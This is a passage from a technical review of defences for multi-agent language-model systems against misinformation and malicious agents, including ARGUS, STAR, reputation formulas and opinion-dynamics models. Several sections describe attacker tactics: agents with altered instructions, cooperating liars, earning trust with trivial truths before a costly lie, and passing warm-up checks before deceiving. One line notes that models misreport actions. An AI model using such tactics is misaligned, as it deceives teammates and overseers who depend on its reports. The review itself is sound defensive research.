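When the attack altered instructions, supplying the true answer lowered toxicity only from 3.50 to 3.32. Removing the re-ranking raised it to 4.55, which cancelled about three-quarters of the benefit of ARGUS. The other two types of attack showed a similar pattern. At face value, this suggests that the main difficulty is getting corrections to the right messages, and that the correction agent usually has the true answer already.

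The success rates follow the same pattern, but the differences are small. With altered instructions, the true answer raised success from 75.9% to 78.7%, or three more tasks out of 108. Without re-ranking, success was 68.5%, one task fewer than with no defence.

However, giving the correction agent the true answer could not have helped much in this test, because Li and colleagues used only falsehoods that contradicted facts models should already have learned. The answer could matter far more on a task that depends on a recent release or a private record.

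The large effect of re-ranking is also hard to explain. In the preprint's settings, ARGUS watches all but one of the channels, so re-ranking would only change which channel it leaves out. Perhaps a fixed ranking leaves the same channel unwatched in every round, and the falsehood keeps getting through there. Removing the re-ranking may also have disabled some other part of the system. Varying the number of watched channels would help separate these explanations.

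Even with the true answer, toxicity was far above the 1.28 average for groups that were not attacked. This may be because ARGUS corrects an agent's messages but not the agent itself. An agent with altered instructions can repeat the same falsehood in every round, and may also put it directly into the final result. This would help explain why one round of correction achieved so little. Over the five rounds, toxicity rose in groups without a defence and fell in groups with ARGUS.

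### Facts the model does not have

ARGUS has a more basic limitation in how it defines misinformation. Li and colleagues define it as content that contradicts the factual knowledge stored in an aligned model, which is one that its developers have trained to behave as intended. This makes the problem manageable, because the correction agent can work without outside evidence. But it leaves out many of the falsehoods that could mislead a working group. Suppose that all of these messages to the coder are false:

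| False message | What the model's stored knowledge can show |
|---|---|
| Text columns always sort dates in calendar order. | That the claim is false |
| The new version, released last week, drops the date type. | Only that such a change would be unusual |
| The booking site's customers never search by date. | Almost nothing, because the evidence is in private records |
| The planner has approved the conversion. | Nothing, because the evidence is in the group's own messages |

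MisinfoTask covers falsehoods like the first. Checking the others requires the release notes, a trial or the group's records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARGUS mainly handles conflicts with stored knowledge. Its results are therefore weak evidence about groups whose work depends on new or private information.

The definition can also count a true but surprising message as misinformation. If the vendor did drop the date type last week, the correction agent might rewrite the researcher's report to argue persuasively that the type is still there, and the upgrade would fail. As chipkkang9 points out, a correction agent with outdated knowledge can confidently produce a false correction. A warning that the claim needs checking would be safer, because the coder would still see the researcher's original words.

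Inferring an aim could still help when the correction agent can't judge the facts. In the database group, the agent could notice that two messages now support storing dates as text, and ask for a trial upgrade before anyone changes the database. The tests of ARGUS don't show how well this would work, because they measured corrections based on stored knowledge.

### Correcting messages from cooperating attackers

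Inferring the aim of false messages should be most useful when several agents are working towards the same one. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested groups in this situation in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*. Their defence, STAR, checks every sentence that every agent sends and doesn't try to infer an aim.

In the main tests, three honest agents and two malicious ones discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Both malicious agents argued for the same wrong answer. In the cooperative version, they could see each other's latest arguments and support them or add new ones. Luo and colleagues used three models and 400 questions from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense and logic. Without a defence, the groups answered 35.67% of questions correctly when the attackers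 worked separately and 30.33% when they cooperated.

STAR's verifier is a language model that labels each sentence correct or incorrect and gives its confidence, *ρ*, between 0 and 1. For each sentence it rejects, it explains the error and writes a corrected statement. The sender's suspicion score is the sum of the verifier's confidence in its rejections:

Ω = Σ *ρ*ₘ, summed over the rejected sentences *m*

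If Ω is above 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the message before other agents use it. The explanations are also meant to alert those agents to similar claims from other attackers. STAR then leaves the suspicious agents out of the final vote.

One question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer was "concert", but the attacker argued for "building". The verifier accepted two sentences about the building's need for power but rejected the conclusion that this was the most fundamental reason. Its confidence was only 0.4, but that was enough to put the attacker over the threshold.

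Averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the groups had these success rates:

| | Attackers working separately | Attackers cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| **ARGUS** | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| **G-Safeguard** | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| **STAR** | 70.0% | 69.6% |

STAR raised success by an average of 36.76 points across the two kinds of attack. It used about twice as many tokens per question as a group with no defence, while ARGUS used 7.66 times as many. In groups of seven agents with three attackers, success with STAR was almost unchanged, at about 70% when the attackers cooperated.

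Most of the benefit came from correcting messages. Against cooperating attackers, STAR achieved about 63% success when it corrected messages but let every agent vote. When it excluded suspicious agents from the vote but didn't correct their messages, success was about 42%, probably because the attackers had persuaded some of the honest agents before the vote.

G-Safeguard did better than ARGUS here, although ARGUS did better on MisinfoTask. The tasks may explain the difference. Every agent in these groups works on the same multiple-choice question, so the group loses little by ignoring one of them. A group that divides its work may lose information that only the ignored agent had. Each team's system also came first in that team's tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

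STAR may work partly because the verifier can answer the questions itself. The verifier receives each question along with the sentences it has to check, and the attackers can't influence it through earlier rounds of discussion. If it can work out the right answer, it can reject any argument for a different one. Luo and colleagues don't report how well the verifier answers the questions on its own. They also suggest adding outside knowledge to STAR, which currently relies on the verifier's own.

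They also don't report how often STAR flags honest agents, only that it detected more than 70% of the malicious ones. Longer messages give the verifier more chances to flag an honest agent by mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true sentences, each time with more than 0.3 confidence, and its errors are independent. An honest agent that sends two sentences would have about a 10% chance of being flagged, and one that sends ten would have about 40%. A researcher agent that explained its evidence in detail would therefore be more likely to lose its vote than one that stated only its conclusion.

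## Trust in the sender

STAR judges each sender only by what it writes in a single discussion. A coder that has worked with the researcher for months also knows how the researcher's earlier messages turned out. It can use that record to estimate how reliable the researcher's messages are, in general or on one subject. This estimate, called sender trust, matters most when the coder can't check a claim itself, for example because the vendor's site is down and there is no time for a trial upgrade.

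### Counting accurate and inaccurate messages

The plain percentage of accurate messages is a poor estimate when the record is short, since a researcher whose only message was accurate would score 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a better formula for online marketplaces such as eBay. If a sender has sent *r* accurate messages and *s* inaccurate ones, the estimated probability that its next message will be accurate is

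(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula treats the sender's true accuracy as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule combines this assumption with the sender's record to give a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each value now is. The formula gives the mean of that distribution. In effect, it adds one accurate message and one inaccurate message to every sender's record. A researcher agent with 18 accurate messages and 2 inaccurate ones gets 19/22, or 0.86, slightly less than its raw accuracy of 0.90.

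To judge the date message, the coder has to combine that figure with its prior of 0.2. If the researcher is right 86% of the time, whether the type is gone or still there, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.61 that the message is true. The coder should still convert the columns, but with much less confidence than 0.86.

### Thin records

A researcher with five accurate messages and no errors gets 6/7, which is also 0.86. The coder has much less evidence about this researcher, but the rating doesn't show it.

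Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, adds a separate number for missing evidence. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies it to trust in neural networks, defines three quantities that add up to 1:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The constant *W* sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty, and Jøsang and Ismail's version uses 2. To get a single probability, the receiver adds belief to *a* × uncertainty, where the base rate *a* is the probability it would assume with no evidence. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, this probability is the beta rating.

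Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, measured the same weakness in another way. Their model, written for software agents that belong to different organisations, calculates the probability that a sender's true accuracy lies within a chosen margin of its rating. They call this probability confidence. With a margin of 0.05, the figures are:

| Record | Rating | Uncertainty | Confidence |
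|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% |
| **5 accurate, 0 inaccurate** | 0.86 | 0.29 | 28% |
| **18 accurate, 2 inaccurate** | 0.86 | 0.09 | 51% |

A TRAVOS agent asks other agents about the sender only when its confidence is below a minimum that the developer sets. Otherwise, it relies on its own experience, because asking takes time and the answers may be misleading.

### What other agents report about a sender

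Suppose the coder has never worked with the researcher, but the tester has, and reports that the researcher sent 18 accurate messages and 2 inaccurate ones. The coder shouldn't treat these as its own observations, since the tester may be careless or dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the tester's belief and disbelief in the researcher each by the coder's belief in the tester, and treat the rest as uncertainty.

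If all five of the tester's reports have been right, the coder's belief in the tester is 5/7, or 0.71. The tester's belief in the researcher is 18/22, or 0.82. The coder's belief in the researcher is therefore 0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58, its disbelief is 0.06, and its uncertainty is 0.35. The rating is 0.76 instead of 0.86. Converted back into counts, the tester's 20 observations are equivalent to fewer than four of the coder's own.

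As with repeated claims, the planner's good opinion of the researcher adds nothing if it comes from the tester.

TRAVOS sorts a reporter's opinions into five bands and checks how accurate its past opinions in the same band as the current one turned out to be. Suppose the tester rates the researcher 0.86, and the coder has received ten messages from agents after the tester rated them between 0.8 and 1. If nine of those messages were accurate, the formula gives a probability of 0.68 that the tester's opinion is accurate, and the coder lowers the researcher's rating towards 0.5, to 0.75. If only five were accurate, the probability is about 0.01 and the coder effectively ignores the tester. The adjustment also stops a reporter from dominating the total by inventing a record of thousands of messages.

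Teacy and colleagues simulated a market with 101 service providers and 20 agents that reported on them. When some or all of the reporters lied, their trust model, TRAVOS, estimated the providers' reliability at least as well as a version of the beta reputation system that discarded unusual opinions. But when all of them lied, both methods did worse than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for every provider. When half the reporters lied, second-hand reports could also make the receiver's estimates worse if it had only ten earlier dealings with each reporter, but not if it had 20.

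*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same ideas to language-model agents. Each agent has a local "watchdog", such as a language model that audits incoming messages. The agent combines the watchdog's findings with testimony from other agents, and keeps a separate beta distribution for how far it trusts each witness. The system needs no central judge, but its ratings depend on how well the watchdog recognises false messages.

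### Newcomers and specialists

A sender with no record gets a rating of 0.5, which could be too generous or too harsh. Jøsang and Ismail note that a dishonest trader can escape a bad reputation by changing its name. An agent with two accurate messages and eight inaccurate ones has a rating of 0.25, so it would double its rating by returning under a new name. A lower starting rating removes this incentive, but it also makes receivers ignore honest newcomers.

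A developer who controls the agents' identities can prevent this, and often knows something about a newcomer. If the new researcher runs on the same model as the last one, with the same instructions and tools, the last one's record could serve as the base rate. The newcomer's assigned role may also give some indication of its reliability.

Specialists are harder to handle because a single rating hides what they are good at. Suppose the researcher's 20 messages divide like this:

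| Subject | Accurate | Inaccurate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices and release dates** | 17 | 0 | 0.95 |
| **Database formats** | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| **All messages** | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |

The coder needs the rating of 0.40 for the date message. This is why Teacy and colleagues recommend separate records for different kinds of obligation. But splitting the record leaves less evidence for each rating. The rating for database formats is based on three messages, and its uncertainty is 0.40.

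A compromise is to use the whole record but give more weight to similar tasks. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, describe a memory that does this for groups of language models. A central model turns each task into an embedding, and the memory stores whether each agent answered it correctly. Leaving out a constant, an agent's score on a new task works out as

score = Σ *c*ᵢ × *f*^(age of *i*) × cos(new task, task *i*)², summed over past tasks *i*

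Here *c*ᵢ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The factor *f*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old results. A past task with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.81, and one with a similarity of 0.3 counts for 0.09.

The memory also records which agents tend to be right or wrong together. This helps the central model judge whether agreement between them is independent evidence. In one test where the reliable agent changed, the memory raised the score of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46% to 71%. On tasks outside the training subjects, using only the memory to choose an agent before any had answered beat both majority voting and always using the best single agent.

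### When a good source goes bad

Suppose the researcher has always relied on one documentation site, and the site is no longer updated. The researcher is as honest and careful as before, but its messages about new versions are now wrong. With a record of 18 accurate messages and 2 inaccurate ones, it would have to send 17 inaccurate messages in a row before its rating fell below 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, *f*, each time a new result arrives. If *f* were 0.8 and both of the researcher's errors came at the start of its record, its rating would be 0.85 and would fall below 0.5 after four false messages instead of 17. The drawback is that the coder can never learn very much about a stable sender. Even after thousands of accurate messages and no errors, the sender's rating would not exceed 0.86.

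*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this system to language models that negotiate repeatedly. The model counts good and bad events in the public record of each negotiation, and ordinary code applies the forgetting factor and calculates trust. The rating always stays between 1/12 and 11/12, as it would if the agent never held more than ten observations. Using code for the arithmetic is sensible, but the result still depends on whether the model classifies the events correctly.

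Forgetting protects the coder faster, but it doesn't identify the outdated site as the problem. The coder would also start to distrust the researcher's reports from other sites, which are as accurate as before, while still trusting a second agent that uses the outdated site. Keeping a record for each source as well as each sender would prevent both errors. This requires messages to name their sources and the coder to have some way to confirm that the researcher used them.

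### Small truths before a large lie

An adversarial sender can build a good record on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and praising each other.

An adversarial researcher could raise its trust rating by sending the coder 48 true but trivial messages, such as release dates, and then falsely report that the date type is gone. Its rating would be 0.98 just before the lie, and would fall only to 0.96 even if the coder discovered it.

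Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. For agents, the weight could depend on how much of the group's score was at stake. If the date message has a weight of 1 and each trivial message has a weight of 0.02, the ratings are very different:

| | Equal weights | Weights by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **After 48 trivial truths** | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| **After one costly falsehood** | 0.96 | 0.49 |

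The sender records in He and colleagues' A-Trust count flagged messages without weighing the stakes, so a sender could dilute its record with low-stakes messages that don't get flagged. The vigilance harness is less exposed to this, because advice with an estimated value near zero hardly changes its running estimate of the advisor.

Weighting by stakes makes deception harder but doesn't prevent it. A patient adversary can help the group with true, important messages until a lie is worth more to it than its reputation. Past messages can't show that a sender is about to change, so a high rating is weak protection against a single message that could ruin the whole job.

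### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these formulas depend on knowing which messages were accurate, but acting on a message can keep the group from finding out. If the coder leaves the date columns alone and the upgrade works, it learns that the researcher was wrong to say the new version had dropped the date type. If it converts the columns, the upgrade may work whether or not the researcher was right, and nobody has a reason to check.

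Counting every unchallenged message as accurate makes this worse. Suppose ten of the researcher's 20 messages were false, but the group noticed only two. The group would record 18 accurate messages and 2 inaccurate ones, and would give a rating of 0.86 to a sender that is right half the time. Checking only suspicious messages would make the rating too low. Checking a random sample gives a fair estimate, but the group has to check some messages it has no reason to doubt.

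Another approach uses the team's result, which somebody usually scores. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) divides the team's reward among the agents in proportion to their estimated contributions, and updates each agent's credibility accordingly. Nobody has to label every message. But an agent that sends a correct report can lose credit if another agent then makes an unrelated mistake, and the method needs a good estimate of each agent's contribution.

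Feng and colleagues rely on correctness labels from outside the group. Accuracy improved consistently when they supplied labels for a larger share of tasks, so this kind of memory should help less in a group that seldom learns the right answer.

### Whether models use the record

Even a good record doesn't help if the model ignores it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, would use one. Each model saw five earlier rounds of answers from two other agents, one always right and the other always wrong, and then their answers to a new question. The earlier answers weren't labeled right or wrong, so the model had to judge them itself.

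Zhou and colleagues trained the models to answer correctly, then reversed the agents' behaviour on the new question, so that the reliable agent gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one a right answer. A model that relied on the agents' past records should have done much worse. When the agents showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by no more than about 5 percentage points, and it rose slightly in two of the four tests. The models judged the new answers and largely ignored who had given them.

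Ignoring the record helped in that test because the record was misleading. But the models weren't judging independently either. When both agents gave wrong answers with reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

The remedy splits the decision into two steps. First, the model gets only the history and writes a short profile of each agent's reliability. Then it gets the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. When the agents gave answers without reasoning, this raised accuracy on programming questions from 50% to 76% for Qwen and from 38% to 64% for Llama, without extra training. An agent that is always right and one that is always wrong are unusually easy to tell apart, so the gains may be smaller with ordinary agents.

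### How trust spreads a belief

In a discussion with several rounds, trust has a cumulative effect, because each agent influences others that then influence it in return. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which two social scientists devised to describe how people's opinions change in groups, makes this effect calculable. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. Agent *i* updates its belief by the rule

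*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *γ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ) × [*α*ᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *α*ᵢ) × Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)]

In this formula, *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s initial belief, and *γ*ᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that belief. Its resistance to peers, *α*ᵢ, is how much it keeps its current belief. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much agent *i* trusts agent *j*, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

Suppose the planner and the coder each start with a belief of 0 that the date columns need converting. They have a stubbornness of 0.2, no added resistance, and equal trust in all three members of the discussion, including themselves. The third member is a compromised researcher whose belief stays fixed at 1. After one round, the planner and coder are at 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27. After two rounds they reach 0.41, and they eventually settle where another round changes nothing:

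*b* = 0.8 × (1/3 + 2/3 × *b*), so *b* ≈ 0.57

That is above the coder's threshold of 0.5, so the coder would convert the columns. If the planner and coder reduce the researcher's weight to 0.1 and share the rest equally, they settle at 0.29, and the coder leaves the columns unchanged.

The researcher added no evidence after its first message, but agents that follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule keep moving towards an agent whose opinion stays fixed. If their stubbornness were zero, they would end up at 1 even with the researcher's weight at 0.1, though it would take longer.

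Reducing trust is one of three ways to increase resistance that Abedini and colleagues derive from the model. The others are to make honest agents more stubborn or more resistant to their peers, and to add more honest agents. The same example shows how much each change might help:

| Change to the group | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.57 |
| **Researcher's weight falls from 1/3 to 0.1** | 0.29 |
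| **Honest agents' stubbornness rises from 0.2 to 0.5** | 0.25 |
| **Group grows from three members to six, with equal weights** | 0.40 |

A more stubborn planner and coder would still settle at 0.25 even if the researcher were right, and the upgrade would fail. Additional agents cost more to run.

The arrangement of channels can also make trust irrelevant. If the planner and coder could hear only the researcher, they would settle at 0.8. Lowering the researcher's weight wouldn't prevent this, because an agent with one neighbour gives that neighbour all of its peer weight.

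### Tests on language-model groups

Abedini and colleagues tested the theory with six models, using 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. One agent in each group kept arguing for a wrong answer over ten rounds. The agents reported their beliefs in every round without using the formula, which Abedini and colleagues fitted to the reports afterwards.

The fitted model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the questions. When fitted to the beliefs up to round seven, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds eight to ten. These results support the model well, but predicting the late rounds is not a very demanding test, since beliefs usually settle within ten rounds.

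They measured attack success as the share of honest agents that changed from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the attacker's position made a large difference:

| Attacker's position | Attack success |
|---|---|
| **At the centre, with all messages passing through it** | 65% |
| **In a group where everyone can write to everyone** | 33% |
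| **At the edge, with a channel only to the centre** | 24% |

The theory predicts this order. Larger groups generally resisted the attacker better, though adding members helped less when the attacker was at the centre. Telling honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive also tended to help, but it had little effect on Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model.

In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Samira Abedini gives the example of agents from different companies working together on an open network. One company could set up its agent to steer the joint decision to its own advantage.

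### Adjusting trust, and how an attacker can exploit it

Reducing the attacker's influence requires knowing which agent to distrust. In the trust-adjusting defence, the owner of the group asks questions with known answers and scores each agent's first answer, before the other agents can influence it. The software then puts a trust weight beside each agent's name in the messages. Receivers are instructed to treat these weights as the main factor in their decision.

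Abedini and colleagues tried three versions of trust scoring. In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's trust is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the software updates trust on a random 20% of the main questions. The third version combines the two.

They also tested an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and started lying afterwards. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three positions and both sets of questions:

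| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker builds trust first | Combined, attacker builds trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| **MiniMax M2.5** | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| **Average** | 22% | 12% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

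Against the simple attacker, the warm-up version cut average attack success from 22% to 7%. With the sparse version, attack success fell for four of the models and rose for MiniMax M2.5, although Abedini and colleagues write that it fell for every model.

When the attacker built trust first, frozen trust was far worse than no defence. Attack success rose from 9% to 95% with GPT-OSS 120B, probably because the honest agents followed instructions to rely on the trust weights and those weights favoured the attacker. A wrong trust score can therefore do more damage than the attacker's arguments alone.

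Abedini and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that continued updates let the defence hold against this attacker. The combined version did much better than frozen trust, but its average of 22% is the same as with no defence. It protected two models but made three others more vulnerable. The attacker had an unusual advantage, though, because it knew which questions were part of the warm-up.

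When trust is based on scores for first answers, an attacker could also give the right answer first, gain trust, and then argue for a wrong answer during the discussion. The experiments didn't include this attack. To catch it, the owner would have to score what agents argue in later rounds as well, and mix questions with known answers into the real work so that the agents can't tell which questions are scored.

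## What an agent must understand about the task and its teammates' roles

A coding agent needs to know the group's goal, its own role, and what each teammate's role allows. It can then judge whether a research agent could have seen what it reports and whether it has the authority to give the instructions it sends. A trust weight, which is a single number assigned to an agent, doesn't show either of these things. Every check on a message relies on some of this knowledge, and without it a check can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

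### Mistaking a step for the objective

Suppose the planner told the coder to "make the upgrade finish without errors", and the coder treats that as the whole objective. Converting the date columns then scores 100 whether or not the new version has dropped the date type, because the upgrade finishes either way. Leaving them alone scores 100 if the type is still there and 0 if it's gone. Since converting never scores lower, the coder would convert on even the weakest evidence that the type is gone. But the group's real objective includes keeping the bookings working, which means the coder should convert only if the probability that the type is gone is above 0.5. The coder therefore needs to know the purpose of each step as well as the step itself.

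An agent also has to know its own role. "The test server restarts at noon" should change what the tester does, but probably not what the coder does. A message can also be true and relevant but require a change that the coder isn't allowed to make alone. If the new version reserves the word "slot", somebody has to rename the column with that name. But if a partner company's software reads the column, the coder may need the planner's approval, so it should pass the message on to the planner before changing anything.

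### What a teammate can see, judge and decide

A teammate's role matters to the coder in three ways: what the teammate can observe (its access), what it is competent to judge, and what it may decide (its authority). In the database group, the roles might look like this:

| | Can observe | Competent to judge | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | The site owner's instructions and everyone's progress | How the steps depend on each other | Which version to install, and when |
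| **Researcher** | The vendor's documentation | What the documentation means | Which pages to read |
| **Coder** | The database and its code | Whether a change will work as written | How to make an approved change |
| **Tester** | The trial system | Whether a trial booking passed | Which trials to run |

Whether a message can be evidence depends on what its sender has access to. The researcher's report raised the coder's probability for the claim from 0.2 to 0.53 because the report is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. The tester can't read the documentation, so if it makes the same claim without having run a trial, it is guessing or repeating someone. A guess is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the coder's probability stays at 0.2, even if the tester is the more careful agent.

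Competence determines how far the ratio rises above 1 for an agent that does have access, and it can vary with the subject.

A message that gives permission is valid only if the sender has the authority to give it, but authority has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Suppose the researcher writes, "According to the notes, the upgrade is reversible. You can skip the backup." The coder can treat the first sentence as evidence. The second gives permission, which the researcher has no authority to do, however reliable its reports are. The tester can't give that permission either, even if every trial has passed. Nobody in the table may decide to skip a backup, so the coder has to make one unless the site's owner says otherwise.

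A developer can list each agent's access and authority, and ordinary software can enforce those lists. But competence has to be estimated from a record or a test, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Knowing who knows what

Psychologists call the shared part of this knowledge *transactive memory*. It lets a group remember more than any one member does, because members keep track of who knows what. Daniel Wegner and two colleagues defined it in 1985 as including both the members' own memories and the communication between them, a definition quoted in *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013). In *Transactive Memory* (1987), Wegner presented the concept as an analysis of the "group mind".

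*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) describes three processes that keep such a memory working: members learn who in the group has which expertise, keep that knowledge up to date, and retrieve information through the right person. Wegner called the result a directory of "who knows what". The coder can leave the vendor documentation to the researcher and only needs to remember that the researcher knows it.

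The directory helps a receiver identify messages from agents that couldn't have known what they claim. It also lets the receiver learn from silence. Suppose the coder knows that the tester has already run date trials on the new version. If the type were gone, the tester would have reported a failure by now 80% of the time. If it weren't, faults in the set-up would have led to such a report 5% of the time. The tester has reported nothing, which has a probability of 0.2 if the type is gone and 0.95 if it isn't, so the coder's estimate that the type is gone falls from 0.53 to about 0.19. A coder that didn't know about the trials couldn't draw this conclusion and would convert the columns.

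Wegner observed that people in close relationships normally develop shared ways of remembering. A newly assembled group of agents has no such history, so the developer has to supply a directory of who knows what or build something that learns it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a memory for agent groups that stores a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of how teams have worked together. The system consults this memory when it divides up a task and assigns roles. The same profiles could help an agent judge the messages it receives.

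*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) describes a different design, in which a shared summary replaces the full transcript. After each round, the software updates the summary with points of consensus, clues to expertise and open issues from all the agents' contributions. This gives the agents much less to read, but if the summary records "the date type is gone" as consensus without naming the researcher, the coder can no longer ask whether the source had access.

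Directories also go out of date. According to *Hivemind* (2026), people stop maintaining them as their workload grows, which is the main reason transactive memory hasn't spread beyond small, stable teams. Software could maintain directories for agents, but only if it detects the changes that matter. If a developer replaces the researcher's live web search with a saved copy of last month's pages, the entry "researcher: vendor documentation" will still look correct.

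### Telling a mistaken sender from a hostile one

The directory covers what the researcher could have seen, while *theory of mind* covers what the researcher now believes and wants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others, and to reason about the world from their perspective. In the false-belief test, one widely used measure, a participant learns that something has changed without another person's knowledge and has to predict what that person will do from the old belief. If the researcher read the vendor's release notes on Monday and the vendor corrected them on Tuesday, a coder that passes this kind of test would expect the researcher to keep reporting Monday's version.

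*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya et al., 2025) describes theory of mind as understanding that other agents' beliefs and goals may differ from one's own. A misinformed sender shares the group's goal but has different beliefs from a well-informed sender, while an adversarial sender has a different goal. Both can send the same message, so the coder has to look at what each would do next.

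Suppose the coder discovers that the date type is still there, so the report was false. It had thought there was a 2% chance that the researcher was adversarial. An honest researcher sends this false report 20% of the time, and an adversarial one always would. The chance that the researcher is adversarial is now

(0.02 × 1) ÷ (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.09

An honest mistake is still much the more likely explanation. The coder then sends the researcher the vendor's current page, which lists the date type. Suppose an honest researcher would withdraw the claim 90% of the time, and an adversarial one 20% of the time. The chance that the researcher is adversarial falls to about 0.02 if it withdraws the claim, and rises to about 0.45 if it repeats the claim without new evidence.

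To estimate these reporting rates, the coder needs the directory to know what an honest researcher would have seen, and theory of mind to predict how it would react to a correction. If another agent with the same source makes the same error, the error probably came from the source. An error about something the sender saw directly is harder to explain as an honest mistake, though this is less true of language models than of people, because models sometimes report actions they never took. Withdrawing a claim doesn't prove good faith, since a clever adversary can also do so when caught in an error.

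Whether the researcher was misinformed or is adversarial affects what the coder does with its later messages. The coder can warn a misinformed researcher about the outdated page and keep using its other reports, but even an adversarial researcher's accurate reports may be meant to set up another lie.

### How well models track other minds

Language models have done well on written tests of theory of mind for some time. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched or beat people on most such tasks, though it was much worse at recognising social blunders. Those tests ask a model to read a short story and answer questions about it, but an agent in a group has to notice for itself that a teammate's beliefs matter and then act accordingly.

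*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a test of an agent's theory of mind. Each agent predicts what the others will do next, and an outside monitor compares the predictions with what happens. Larger errors are taken to indicate a weaker theory of mind, but the measure is imperfect because an agent could also predict badly when its teammate behaves erratically.

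Reasoning more deeply about teammates isn't always better. An agent might consider what the tester believes, or go a level deeper and consider what the tester thinks the coder believes. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that agents coordinate worse when they reason at different depths, because one of them reasons too little or too much about the other. The paper proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier interactions and uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action. The tests were a repeated game, two navigation tasks and a cooking game. They measured how well agents coordinate their actions rather than how well they judge messages, but the same mismatch could plausibly lead a coder to mistake a careless report for a clever deception.

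### Facts that only one agent holds

Hidden-profile tasks test whether a group can use knowledge that its members hold separately. All members receive the same shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, and each also receives private facts. They can find the right answer only by combining their private facts. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985 to study human groups. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

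Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

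- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The bridge is therefore about to flood and the tunnel is probably blocked, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single one of the four facts rules out a route, so an agent that considers only its own fact has little reason to share it. Even if the agent does, a receiver that judges each message separately has little reason to keep it.

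Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, while discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its skill at solving the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well it would do in a group.

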